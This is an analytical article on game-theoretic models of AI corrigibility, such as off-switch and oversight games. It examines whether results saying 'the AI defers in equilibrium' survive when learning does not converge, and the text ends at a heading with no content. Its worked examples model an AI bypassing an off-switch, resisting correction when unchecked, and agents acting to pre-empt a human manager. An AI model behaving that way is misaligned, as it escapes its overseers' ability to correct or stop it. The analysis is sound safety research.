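# What equilibrium-based AI safety guarantees establish when learning does not converge

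## The games, equilibria and learning rules involved

An AI system defers when it lets a person correct it or shut it down even though it could have avoided this. Researchers call a system with that disposition corrigible. Some AI safety researchers study deference using game theory. They model the person and the AI as two players, each with a few possible actions and a payoff that depends on what both players do. They then look for an equilibrium, a pair of behaviours where neither player can gain by changing only their own behaviour. A typical result is that the AI defers in equilibrium.

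A result that the AI defers in equilibrium describes players whose behaviour has already settled. In practice, the AI may still be in training, and its overseer may still be learning when a check is worth the effort. Each changes its behaviour in response to the other, and the definition of an equilibrium does not guarantee that they will reach one. What the overseer can conclude from the result depends on the payoffs and on how the two players learn.

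### The off-switch situation

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed the basic model. A robot is considering an action. It can act at once and bypass the human, announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off. The action's value to the human can be positive or negative, and a switched-off robot is worth 0. The robot's goal is to get the best outcome for the human, but only the human knows what the action is worth.

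Whether waiting is the robot's best choice depends on how the human will decide. Suppose the robot believes its action has a 70% chance of being worth +10 and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is then worth 4 on average. Waiting for a human who never errs is worth 7, because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one. If the human makes the wrong call 40% of the time, waiting is worth only 3, and the robot serves the human better by acting at once. A human who is still learning may not yet decide reliably enough to give the robot an incentive to defer.

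Researchers can draw such games as multi-agent influence diagrams. Rectangles stand for decisions, circles for chance events and diamonds for payoffs. Arrows show influence and what each player knows when deciding (Hammond, Fox et al., *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, 2021).

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study a version in which each player sees only part of the situation. They explicitly assume that both players receive the same payoff, that both know the structure of the game, and that answering takes the human no time or effort. The last assumption is hard to accept for an overseer with many other things to review.

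### The ask/oversee example

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) includes a penalty for using the overseer's attention. The AI proposes actions using a fixed, pretrained policy. At each step, it chooses whether to *play* (go ahead with the proposal) or *ask* (defer), while the human simultaneously chooses whether to *trust* or *oversee*. The human can replace or stop the proposed action only if the AI asks and the human oversees. Otherwise, the proposal goes through. Overman and Bayati gave the human no way to override an AI that plays because they wanted to model settings where forced intervention is too burdensome or not feasible.

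One of their test environments is a grid with patches of lava that the AI's original training did not include. Both players there lose 50 when the AI takes an unsafe step, 0.1 when it asks and 0.1 when the human oversees. (A further charge of 0.05 per step falls on every choice alike, so it can be left out.) The ask/oversee example shrinks this to a single step. Assume that the proposal is unsafe with probability 0.2 and that oversight always catches an unsafe proposal. Letting the proposal through then costs 0.2 × 50 = 10 on average, and the payoffs, which are the same for both players, are these:

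| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **AI plays** | −10 | −10.1 |
| **AI asks** | −10.1 | −0.2 |

A *best response* is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff against the other's current behaviour. If the human oversees, the AI's best response is to ask. If the human trusts, the AI's best response is to play, because asking would lower its payoff by 0.1 and change nothing else.

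In a *Nash equilibrium*, every player's behaviour is a best response to everyone else's. The equilibrium is *strict* if each player has only one best response, so any player who alone changes behaviour does worse. Strict equilibria never involve randomising, and they remain equilibria when the payoffs change slightly, which is why *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games* (2023) treats them as special among Nash equilibria. In a *mixed* equilibrium, at least one player randomises.

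Ask/oversee and play/trust are both strict equilibria, because a player who deviates alone from either one does worse. That player's payoff drops from −0.2 to −10.1 at ask/oversee, and from −10 to −10.1 at play/trust. The second loss is much smaller, but a strict equilibrium only requires that there be some loss. Both players would be 9.8 points better off at ask/oversee than at play/trust, but neither can move them there alone.

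Asking always lowers the AI's payoff by 0.1, but it avoids a loss of 10 if the human is overseeing. If the human oversees with probability q, asking is better when 10q > 0.1, that is, when q is above 1%. The table is symmetric, so overseeing is better for the human only if the AI asks more than 1% of the time. When both probabilities are exactly 1%, neither player has a reason to prefer either action, so the game has a third, mixed equilibrium there. Each player's expected payoff in this equilibrium is −10.001, almost the same as in play/trust.

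So "the AI defers in equilibrium" is true of this game at one equilibrium and false at another. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop avoid this ambiguity in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025), where two AI agents can each hand their choice to a human. They define the game as corrigible only when it has a single Nash equilibrium and both agents hand over the choice there. Ask/oversee would fail the equivalent test for one AI and one human. For games with several equilibria, they write that the practical meaning of the solution will likely depend on the system's initial conditions, its capacity to learn and the details of the application.

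### The inspection example

In ask/oversee the players want the same thing and can fail only by not coordinating. The inspection example, with invented numbers, has a conflict of interest in it. The AI gains by resisting correction as long as nobody looks, and the human would rather not spend the effort of looking. Deferring gives the AI 0. Resisting gives it +1 if the human does not check and −4 if the human does. A check costs the human 1, and resistance that goes unchecked costs the human 9. Each cell below has the AI's payoff first:

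| | Human does not check | Human checks |
|---|---|---|
| **AI defers** | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |
| **AI resists** | +1, −9 | −4, −1 |

No cell of this table is an equilibrium. If the AI always defers, the human gains 1 by not checking. If the human never checks, the AI gains by resisting. If the AI always resists, the human does better to check, and if the human always checks, the AI does better to defer. There is also no equilibrium in which only one player randomises, because that player would have a single best response to the other's fixed action and so no reason to mix.

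Both players must therefore randomise, and a player is willing to do that only if both actions have the same expected payoff. Let c be the probability that the human checks. The AI's expected payoff is (1 − c) − 4c = 1 − 5c from resisting and 0 from deferring, so it is indifferent when c = 1/5. Let r be the probability that the AI resists. The human loses 1 by checking and 9r on average by not checking, so the human is indifferent when r = 1/9. In the game's only equilibrium, the AI resists with probability 1/9 and the human checks with probability 1/5.

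In equilibrium, the AI defers in 8/9 of rounds, so here, too, somebody could describe it as deferring. But in 1/9 × 4/5 = 4/45 of rounds, about 9%, it resists and nobody catches it.

Each player's equilibrium rate depends on the other player's payoffs rather than their own, so a larger penalty for the AI does not reduce how often it resists in equilibrium. If the AI's loss when caught doubles from 4 to 8, its rate of resistance remains 1/9, and the human's rate of checking falls from 1/5 to 1/9. Halving the human's loss from each check does reduce resistance, from 1/9 to 1/18.

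### Correlated play

In a Nash equilibrium, players randomise independently, but players who see a common signal or react to a shared history can coordinate. A *correlated equilibrium* is a probability distribution over joint actions in which no player, knowing only their own assigned action, can gain by switching to another. For example, the AI and the human in ask/oversee could follow a coin toss every morning, with heads meaning ask/oversee and tails meaning play/trust. An AI assigned "ask" can infer that the human will oversee, so it has no reason to play, and the other cases work the same way. The coin toss is therefore a correlated equilibrium, with an average value of −5.1 and no oversight on half of all days.

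A *coarse correlated equilibrium* meets the weaker condition that no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed action and ignoring the signal. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium (Piliouras, Rowland and colleagues, *Evolutionary Dynamics and Φ-Regret Minimization in Games*, 2021).

When each player has only two actions, as in both examples, the conditions for correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium coincide, because committing to "ask" amounts to switching whenever the signal was "play". The conditions can differ when a player has a third action. Suppose the AI can also play wastefully, which lowers both players' payoffs by another 0.05, and tails now means wasteful play with trust. Following the coin is worth −5.125 on average. Always asking would give the AI −5.15 and always playing −10.05,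 and the human cannot gain from a fixed action either, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because on tails the AI would gain 0.05 by playing in the ordinary way. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, the AI can therefore spend half its time using an action that is worse than another one whatever the human does.

### Regret

These equilibria matter for learners because of their connection to regret, a measure that looks back over a whole history of play. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, defines the per-round *external regret* after n rounds as

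R = (1/n) × [ maxₐ Σᵢ uᵢ(a) − Σᵢ uᵢ(aᵢ) ],

where uᵢ(a) is what action a would have earned in round i and aᵢ is the action that the player in fact took. In words, it is the total that the best single action would have earned, minus the total that the player did earn, divided by the number of rounds. If the AI plays in all of 100 rounds of ask/oversee and the human oversees in 60 of them, the AI collects −1,006. Asking every time would have brought −416. Its external regret is 5.9 per round. The calculation holds the human's 100 moves fixed and leaves out how the human might have reacted to an AI that asked. Computer scientists call a learning method *no-regret* if its per-round regret shrinks to zero as the rounds go on, whatever the other player does.

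*Swap regret* is a more demanding measure. It is how much better the player would have done by replacing each action, every time it was played, with another of the player's choice. The AI with the wasteful third action has no external regret, since the coin beats every fixed action. Its swap regret is 0.025 per round, because it wastes 0.05 on half of the days.

If every player's external regret vanishes, the distribution of their recorded joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, and if every player's swap regret vanishes, it approaches the set of correlated equilibria. More precisely, if no player's total swap regret over T rounds exceeds R, then no player could gain more than R/T per round by swapping actions in that distribution (*Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*, 2023). These results describe the time average, meaning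 the behaviour averaged over all rounds so far. The last iterate, meaning the behaviour at the latest step, can still keep moving, and Piliouras and colleagues point out that this happens even in games with two players and two actions.

### Replicator dynamics and policy gradient

The idea that players reach an equilibrium by experience goes back to John Nash himself. Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Regularized Learning in Games*, quote his remark that players may lack the ability or the inclination to calculate an equilibrium, and that they are supposed to adapt by gathering evidence on how well their options do. *Learning dynamics* is the general name for a rule by which players adapt, and the rule that theorists have studied most is the *replicator dynamics*:

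dxₐ/dt = xₐ (uₐ − ū).

Here xₐ is the probability of action a, uₐ is its payoff against the other player's current behaviour, and ū is the player's average payoff over all their actions. Actions that do better than average become more frequent, at a rate proportional to both how much better they do and how frequent they already are. An action with probability zero stays at zero.

For the ask/oversee example, with p the probability that the AI asks and q the probability that the human oversees, the rule becomes

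dp/dt = p(1 − p)(10q − 0.1) and dq/dt = q(1 − q)(10p − 0.1).

The 1% threshold is now the point at which the last bracket changes sign. Facing a human who oversees half of the time, the AI asks more and more. Facing one who oversees one time in two hundred, it asks less and less. For the inspection example the rule is

dr/dt = r(1 − r)(1 − 5c) and dc/dt = c(1 − c)(9r − 1),

and both rates of change are zero at the mixed equilibrium, r = 1/9 and c = 1/5.

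Replicator dynamics runs in continuous time, and its discrete-time counterpart is *exponential weights*. The learner gives each action a weight and picks actions with probability proportional to their weights. After every round, it multiplies each action's weight by a factor that increases with the payoff the action would have earned. In one of Hartline's examples, an action's weight doubles each time its payoff would have been 1. With a suitable step size, this method is no-regret.

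Developers who train AI systems by trial and error often use a different learning rule, *policy gradient*. The system tries actions, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters in the direction that raises expected reward, so actions with better than average results become more likely. Overman and Bayati used policy gradient to train each player of the Oversight Game separately, including in a version where language models played the AI and the human.

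Policy gradient looks like replicator dynamics, and the two differ by one factor. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues work out the simplest case in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019). There is one situation, the learner sees the payoffs of all actions, and a function called softmax turns a score for each action into a probability. Policy gradient then changes the score of action a by

(step size) × xₐ × (uₐ − ū),

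while exponential weights amounts to the same update without the xₐ. An action that the system has nearly given up therefore recovers slowly, however good it has become. In a game with two actions, the extra factor multiplies the speed of the replicator dynamics by 2p(1 − p). Take an AI that asks 1% of the time and a human who has just begun to oversee always. Asking now pays enormously, and under policy gradient it becomes more frequent about fifty times more slowly than under the replicator dynamics.

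Hennes and colleagues also measured the effect on regret in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. The opponent showed heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The total regret of exponential weights stayed nearly constant however long the game was, but policy gradient's total regret grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, even with its step size tuned separately for each length. When they gave the learner a third action that always lost, policy gradient's total regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds, so its regret per round did not shrink. A theorem about no-regret learners may therefore fail to cover an AI that learned by policy gradient, even in a game this small.

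## Reading what an equilibrium claim states

To judge the sentence "the AI defers in equilibrium", a reader has to recover the precise statement behind it. The place to begin is the game itself: who the players are, what they can do, and what each of them knows and wants. Some papers let the human choose strategically, while others fix the human's behaviour in advance. Then comes the equilibrium concept. A claim may cover all Nash equilibria, only the *pure* ones, in which nobody randomises, or only the best joint behaviour that the game allows. What remains is the quantifier, and published claims differ most here:

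- Existence: at least one equilibrium is safe.
- Uniqueness: the game has exactly one equilibrium, and it is safe.
- Universality: every equilibrium is safe, however many there are.
- Reachability: players who learn by a stated rule, from stated starting points, end up at a safe equilibrium.

Uniqueness implies universality, and universality implies existence in any game that has an equilibrium. None of the three implies reachability, because the definition of an equilibrium contains no learning rule. The ask/oversee game has a safe equilibrium, but it is not unique. The inspection example has a unique equilibrium, and whether it is safe depends on whether the overseer can tolerate uncaught resistance in 9% of rounds. A claim can also be true only because no equilibrium of the kind it describes exists. For example, "the AI defers in every pure equilibrium" is true of the inspection example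 because that game has no pure equilibrium.

### A human whose behaviour is given

In the off-switch game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure the robot's incentive to wait for the human as

Δ = E[π(U) U] − max{E[U], 0}.

Here U is the value of the robot's action to the human, about which the robot is uncertain, and π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better alternative, either acting at once or switching off. In the earlier 70/30 example, Δ is 7 − 4 = 3 for a human who never errs. If the human errs with probability e, the value of waiting is 7 − 10e, and the incentive to wait disappears once e reaches 30%.

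Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human never errs, Δ is never negative, and it is strictly positive when the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. If the robot is certain of the action's value, waiting is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational.

They also model a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, with π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). A larger β means a more erratic human. At β = 1, the human allows an action worth +1 about 73% of the time and an action worth +5 more than 99% of the time. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

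Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C),

where π′ is the rate at which the human's permission becomes more likely as the action gets better, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty pushes the robot towards waiting, and the risk of a mistaken correction pushes it away. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, turned this into a simple threshold: the robot is willing to wait exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

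With μ = 1, σ = 2 and β = 1, the threshold is 2 and the robot waits. If the robot learns more about what the human wants, so that σ falls to 1 while μ stays the same, the threshold drops to 0.5 and the robot stops waiting. Learning by the human has the opposite effect, because it lowers β, which raises the threshold. Whether the robot defers during learning therefore depends on who learns faster, which the theorem does not cover.

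In all these results the human's policy π is an input. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes it as a model of how rational the human is, and Agrawal and colleagues point out that the robot is the only decision-maker in their version. So the theorem gives the robot's best response to one kind of human, which is not yet a claim about equilibria.

The answer changes when the human can choose a policy. Suppose the human intends to press the switch whenever the robot asks. In the 70/30 example, the robot then gets 0 by asking and 4 by acting, so it acts. The human loses nothing by intending this, because the robot never asks. These two policies therefore form a Nash equilibrium in which the robot bypasses the human. Game theorists exclude such cases with a stricter concept, *subgame perfect equilibrium*, which requires good choices even at points that play never reaches.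 A human who is still learning may not meet this standard, because they get no practice in answering if the robot never asks.

### Optimal play with private information

Garber and colleagues let the AI and the human observe different things but keep the human perfectly rational. Their solution concept is the *optimal policy pair*, a pair of policies with the highest possible expected payoff. Every optimal pair is also a Nash equilibrium because both players receive the same payoff, and neither can raise it above its maximum by changing policy alone.

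Their File Deletion Game shows how an AI can end up bypassing a rational human. A human wants to delete some files, and an AI has obtained code for the job. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the AI knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs for both players:

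| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the AI always asks, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 7/4. Garber and colleagues report that this is the only optimal pair of strategies. No Nash equilibrium of this game has the AI always asking, because the human's best reply would be to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, and the AI would then gain by running legacy code without asking.

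The game also has worse equilibria. In one, the AI asks about legacy code and runs modern code without asking, while the human agrees when the version is 1.0 and refuses when it is 2.0. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, but the average payoff is only 3/4. A result about optimal play therefore doesn't establish whether two learners would find the optimum.

Garber and colleagues show that if the AI's observations add nothing to what the human's observations reveal about the situation, the AI always waits in at least one optimal pair. This does not establish that it waits in every optimal pair or in every equilibrium. They also show that moving closer to this condition, by giving the human more information or the AI less, can make the AI defer less often in optimal play.

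### Several AI agents

Dable-Heath and colleagues require a unique equilibrium in their definition of a corrigible game. They assume that the human plays a fixed strategy, arguing that a person is unlikely to understand an AI system's model of the world well enough to respond to it strategically. They then vary how rational the human is and what the two agents believe about their payoffs, and compute the equilibria. When the agents are unsure whether their interests conflict, every setting has a single equilibrium, but in some settings the agents randomise and ask for supervision only part of the time. Over some ranges of these settings, an agent asks more often as the human becomes less rational. Uniqueness rules out other equilibria, but Dable-Heath and colleagues leave the effect of learning dynamics to future work.

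Agrawal and colleagues use a definition closer to universality. They call a group of agents corrigible if everyone waiting is a Nash equilibrium and if, in every pure Nash equilibrium, each agent finds waiting at least as good as acting or switching off. They ask whether agents that would each defer alone still defer in a group.

In their main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one human manager can stop either campaign. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. If both campaigns run, they share the budget 40/60 and the payoff is the corresponding weighted average. The manager is noisy, with β = 1. An agent whose counterpart is switched off prefers waiting to acting, though narrowly, by 0.49 to 0.48. With both agents active, their expected payoffs are as follows (switching off is never a best response,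 so it can be left out):

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If both agents are waiting, agent 1 gains 0.02 by acting. Agent 2 then gains 0.07 by acting too, after which neither gains by going back to waiting. Both acting is the only pure equilibrium, although both agents expect less from it than from waiting together. Each agent expects the other's campaign to lose money, and acts to prevent the manager from running that campaign alone.

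The problem does not arise if payoffs are additive, meaning that two actions together are worth the sum of their separate values. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, in this case, if each agent strictly prefers to wait when alone, the only pure equilibrium is for all of them to wait. Their proof also shows that waiting is each agent's best choice *whatever the other agent does*, which is more useful for learners because an agent can discover that waiting is best before the other's behavior settles.

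But additivity is fragile. With σ = 1 and β = 1, an agent on its own waits if it expects its action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5, so an agent that expects 0.4 waits. If acting together adds a constant bonus of 0.15, its expected contribution rises to 0.55 when the other agent acts, and it no longer waits. The agents' beliefs also stay fixed in the analysis, and Agrawal and colleagues list belief updating among the open questions.

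### The assumptions of the Oversight Game

Overman and Bayati go further than these papers, because they treat both the AI and the human as learners and cite a convergence theorem for them. The Oversight Game is a *Markov game*: play moves through a series of states, and a player's value V is the expected sum of rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some discount factor γ below 1. Their central assumption is that the game is a *Markov potential game*. There must be one function Φ of both players' policies such that, whenever one player alone changes policy, that player's value changes by exactly as much as Φ. Each value then splits into two parts:

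V_AI = Φ(π_AI, π_H) + U_AI(π_H) and V_H = Φ(π_AI, π_H) + U_H(π_AI).

The terms U are whatever part of a player's value that player cannot influence.

The simplest way to meet the assumption is to give both players the same reward, and then Φ is their common value and both U terms are zero. The ask/oversee example has this form. If the AI asks with probability p and the human oversees with probability q,

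Φ(p, q) = −10 − 0.1p − 0.1q + 10pq.

The inspection example fails the test. Start with an AI that defers and a human who does not check. The AI gains 1 by resisting, the human then gains 8 by checking, the AI gains 4 by deferring again, and the human gains 1 by ceasing to check. Play is now back where it started, so Φ should have its original value, but the four gains require it to have risen by 14.

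Overman and Bayati also describe a protocol without shared rewards, in which the human can correct the system only by shutting it down. They present it as another potential game, but their proof assumes that it is one. In a one-step version, the same round trip leaves a difference between the AI's and the human's values for the proposed action. Φ therefore exists only if both players value the action equally, which is a narrow case when rewards are not shared.

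The second assumption, *ask-burden*, is that U_H must not fall when the AI switches from asking to playing in some state. This excludes a human who benefits from the AI's questions in some way that Φ does not record, for instance by learning from them. The assumption holds automatically when rewards are shared.

### What its theorems cover

Theorem 1 covers the case where, starting from any pair of policies, the AI switches from asking to playing at any one state. If the switch does not lower the AI's value, it does not lower the human's value either. The human's policy stays fixed in the proof, so U_AI does not change and the AI's gain equals the rise in Φ. The human gains the same rise in Φ plus any change in U_H, and that change cannot be negative under the ask-burden assumption.

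If the human trusts and the AI asks, both players receive −10.1. If the AI then switches to playing, both receive −10. The switch helps the AI and does not hurt the human, as Theorem 1 guarantees, but it also brings the players to play/trust, the unsafe equilibrium, where one proposal in five is unsafe and nobody can stop it. Theorem 1 compares playing with asking only when the human's behaviour stays the same, so it does not cover the difference between play/trust and ask/oversee.

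Overman and Bayati give weaker guarantees for games that slightly violate the assumptions. If the two players' values never differ by more than δ, any switch to playing that gains the AI more than 2δ also benefits the human. If their rewards consist of a shared term plus private terms of size at most κ, a switch that benefits the AI can lower the human's value by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). This bound is loose when future rewards count heavily. For γ = 0.99 it is 400κ, so private terms of size up to 0.5 would permit a loss of 200, equal to four undiscounted lava violations.

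Theorem 2 requires shared rewards made up of a penalty for unsafe actions and the costs of asking and overseeing. A joint policy is safe if it has zero probability of ever executing an unsafe action. Assuming that a safe policy exists, the theorem concerns the one with the lowest cost of asking and overseeing. That policy is safe by definition, and the theorem shows that it is also a Nash equilibrium *of the game restricted to safe policies*, so neither player can lower the cost alone while keeping play safe.

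The restriction to safe policies matters because learners do not obey it. In the ask/oversee example, the only safe policy is for the AI always to ask and the human always to oversee. With no safe alternative to switch to, the theorem holds trivially. It would still hold if the penalty for an unsafe step were 0.25 instead of 50. But letting the proposal through would then lose 0.05 on average, compared with 0.1 for asking, so an AI not restricted to safe policies would gain by playing instead of asking. Ask/oversee would no longer be an equilibrium in the full game, though it would remain one among safe policies.

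Theorem 3 bounds how much performance this safe policy loses on the original task. If each correction loses at most ε compared with following the pretrained policy, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ). Like Theorem 2, it describes one particular joint policy.

Theorem 5 removes the restriction by making the penalty large. Let λ be the penalty, and suppose there is some η > 0 such that every policy that is not safe has at least probability η of a violation. If

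λ > (c_ask + c_over) / ((1 − γ)η),

then every global maximiser of Φ is safe, where c_ask and c_over are the costs of asking and overseeing. In the one-step example with non-randomising players, η is 0.2 and γ is 0, so any penalty above 1 is enough and 50 is plenty. The margin condition is stricter than it looks, though. If the human always oversees and the AI asks in all but one of a thousand cases, the probability of a violation is only 0.0002, and rarer lapses bring it as close to zero as one likes. With randomised policies, then, this example has no η at all, even though its global maximum is in fact ask/oversee. The proof also charges a violation at its full penalty, while the players' objective discounts a violation at step t by γᵗ. Where danger lies many steps ahead, the penalty may have to be larger than the formula gives.

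### From some equilibrium to the safe one

For convergence, Overman and Bayati rely on *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021). Its theorem assumes that every player follows the gradient of their own value and adjusts their action probabilities directly, rather than through softmax scores. In a potential game, these separate steps amount to gradient ascent on the potential function Φ. The ascent reaches a point where Φ is nearly flat in every direction still open to the players. Leonardos and colleagues prove that any such point is an ε-Nash policy, meaning that no player can gain more than ε by changing their policy alone. The number of steps grows at most in proportion to 1/ε², or 1/ε⁶ if the players estimate their gradients from samples.

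A climb of this kind finds a peak, but not necessarily the highest one. If the AI starts out asking and the human starts out overseeing with probability 0.5% each, both probabilities are below the 1% threshold, so they fall to zero. The players have then converged to play/trust, which is a Nash equilibrium, as the theorem guarantees. Leonardos and colleagues note that Nash policies need not be unique and can differ in value.

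The theorems therefore do not together show that learning produces deference. Convergence leads to *some* equilibrium, Theorem 2 is about one specific policy, and Theorem 5 is about the global maximum of Φ. One would also need to show that every equilibrium is safe, that learning finds the global maximum, or that it starts at a point that leads to a safe equilibrium. A larger penalty would not guarantee deference either. If the penalty in ask/oversee rises a hundredfold to 5,000, the AI's average payoff against a trusting human is −1,000 if it plays and −1,000.1 if it asks. Play/trust remains a strict equilibrium at any penalty, because neither player can prevent the violation alone. The larger penalty does shrink the set of starting points that lead there, since asking is now better for the AI whenever the human oversees more than 0.01% of the time.

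The older off-switch results avoid this difficulty by assuming that the human always oversees. Overman and Bayati recover the original off-switch game from theirs by adding this requirement, which removes the "trusts" column from the ask/oversee table, including the play/trust outcome.

Overman and Bayati anticipate the objection that real people and AI systems may not form a potential game. They answer that their conditions are "specifications for the oversight interface", which a designer can meet by choosing suitable costs and penalties. For lay readers, they describe this as designing the rewards so that cooperation is "the natural outcome". This is a fair answer for the AI, since its developer chooses its training reward. It is weaker for the human, because no designer sets how much people value their own time and attention. The answer also does not address which equilibrium the players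 reach, since ask/oversee has exactly the shared reward they specify and play/trust is still an equilibrium. Their trained players did learn to coordinate on oversight, but that is evidence about the runs they tried, and the theorems do not extend it to other runs.

The table sets out each claim with its quantifier.

| Source | Claim | Quantifier | Left unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Waiting is a best choice for the robot if the human never errs | One given human policy | That a learning human comes to follow that policy |
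| Garber and colleagues | The AI always waits if its observations add nothing to the human's | Some optimal policy pair | That learners find an optimal pair, and this one if there are several |
| Dable-Heath and colleagues | A game is corrigible if both agents defer at its single equilibrium | Uniqueness, with a fixed human strategy | That learning settles at the equilibrium |
| Agrawal and colleagues | With additive payoffs, agents that strictly prefer waiting alone also wait together | Unique pure equilibrium | Deference with changing beliefs or payoffs that do not add up |
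| Overman and Bayati, Theorem 1 | A switch from asking to playing that does not hurt the AI does not hurt the human | Every such switch, with the human's policy unchanged | That the resulting behaviour is safe |
| Overman and Bayati, Theorem 2 | The cheapest safe policy is an equilibrium among safe policies | Existence | That it survives unsafe deviations, and that learning reaches it |
| Overman and Bayati, Theorem 5 | The best joint policies are safe if the penalty is large enough | Every global maximiser of Φ | That learning reaches a global maximum |
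| Leonardos and colleagues | Independent policy gradient reaches an approximate Nash policy | Reachability of some equilibrium | That this equilibrium is safe |

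## Asking why the players would be in equilibrium

A result about an equilibrium is useful only if there is some reason to expect the players to be in it. Game theorists have offered two kinds of reason, which the economist Ken Binmore named in *Modeling Rational Players* (1987). In an *eductive* justification, the players reason their way to the equilibrium by working out what the others will do. In an *evolutive* one, they reach it by trying things and keeping what works. The eductive justification requires the players to know a great deal about the game and each other. The evolutive one requires much less knowledge, but it depends on how the players adjust and how long they have.

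### What reasoning alone can exclude

A rational player chooses only actions that are best responses to some belief about what the other player will do. If both players know this, they can rule out all other actions. Some of the remaining actions may then no longer be a best response to any belief that is still possible, so the players rule these out too, and repeat the process until they can remove nothing more. Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently introduced this procedure in 1984, and game theorists call the remaining actions *rationalizable*. The procedure assumes that the game and the players' rationality are *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

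Deletion removes the wasteful third action from the earlier variant of ask/oversee, but nothing from the original game, where each action is a best response to one of the other player's actions. Combinations that are not equilibria therefore survive too. For example, the AI may ask because it expects oversight, while the human trusts because they expect the AI to play. Both then lose 10.1, though neither reasoned incorrectly.

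We can't eliminate any actions in the inspection example either. The AI can justify resisting if it expects no check. It can expect no check if it believes that the human expects it to defer, and that the human expects this because they think the AI expects a check. The AI would expect a check if it thought the human expected it to resist, which returns the chain to its start. Every action in the game appears in this cycle, so in both examples, common knowledge of rationality is compatible with all four outcomes.

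The economist Roger Guesnerie studied when deletion does lead to a single point, and called such an equilibrium *eductively stable*. His standard case is a market in which farmers plant before they know the price. Suppose the price will be 12 minus the total crop, but never below 0, and the farmers plant a total crop equal to half the price they expect. The equilibrium price is 8, since an expected price of 8 leads to a crop of 4. Farmers can deduce this price without assuming it. The price cannot exceed 12, so the crop cannot exceed 6 and the price cannot fall below 6. Then the crop must be at least 3 and the price at most 9. The next two steps narrow the range to between 7.5 and 8.25, and further steps bring it closer to 8.

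Now suppose the farmers plant twice the price they expect. The equilibrium price is 4, but reasoning no longer leads to it. If the farmers expected a price of 12, they would plant 24, which would push the price to 0. If they expected a price of 0, they would plant nothing and the price would be 12, so reasoning never narrows the range of prices. Reasoning leads to the equilibrium in the first market because each farmer's choice depends only weakly on what they expect of the others. In ask/oversee, the AI switches from never asking to always asking when its estimate of the human's oversight passes 1%, so the two examples resemble the second market.

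### What the players would have to know

To get from rationality to a Nash equilibrium, the players need to know something about each other's choices or beliefs. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) work out how much. They first observe that if each player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others have chosen, then the choices form a Nash equilibrium, even if no player knows that the others know these things.

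Their main result for two players replaces knowledge of choices with knowledge of *conjectures*. A player's conjecture is the probability they give to each of the other's actions. If both players know the payoffs, know that both are rational and know both conjectures, then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. "Knowing" something here means giving it probability 1.

This is demanding in the inspection example. Suppose the human believes that the AI resists half of the time. The human will then check, because checking loses 1 and not checking loses 4.5 in expectation. The AI knows what the human believes and knows that the human is rational, so it expects a check and defers. But the human can follow this reasoning too, and so can't keep believing that the AI resists half of the time. The only pair of conjectures consistent with this reasoning is that the human gives resistance a probability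 of exactly 1/9 and the AI gives a check a probability of exactly 1/5.

In this account, 1/9 describes the human's uncertainty about the AI, which may already have settled on one action. At the conjectured rates, resisting and deferring are equally good for the AI, so an AI that is certain to resist satisfies the theorem as well as one that randomises. The earlier figure of 9% uncaught resistance depends on the further assumption that the AI's behaviour matches the human's conjecture.

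In ask/oversee, three pairs of conjectures meet the conditions, one for each equilibrium, and the theorem does not select among them. With three or more players, such as an overseer and two AI agents that all choose strategically, Aumann and Brandenburger need stronger conditions. The conjectures must be common knowledge, and the players must have a *common prior*, meaning that their probabilities differ only because their information differs. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Aumann and Brandenburger note that players may also reach an equilibrium by accident. But a developer who argues that the players reach equilibrium by reasoning has to explain how the human and the AI came to know each other's expectations, which the theorem assumes.

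### Learning to predict the other player

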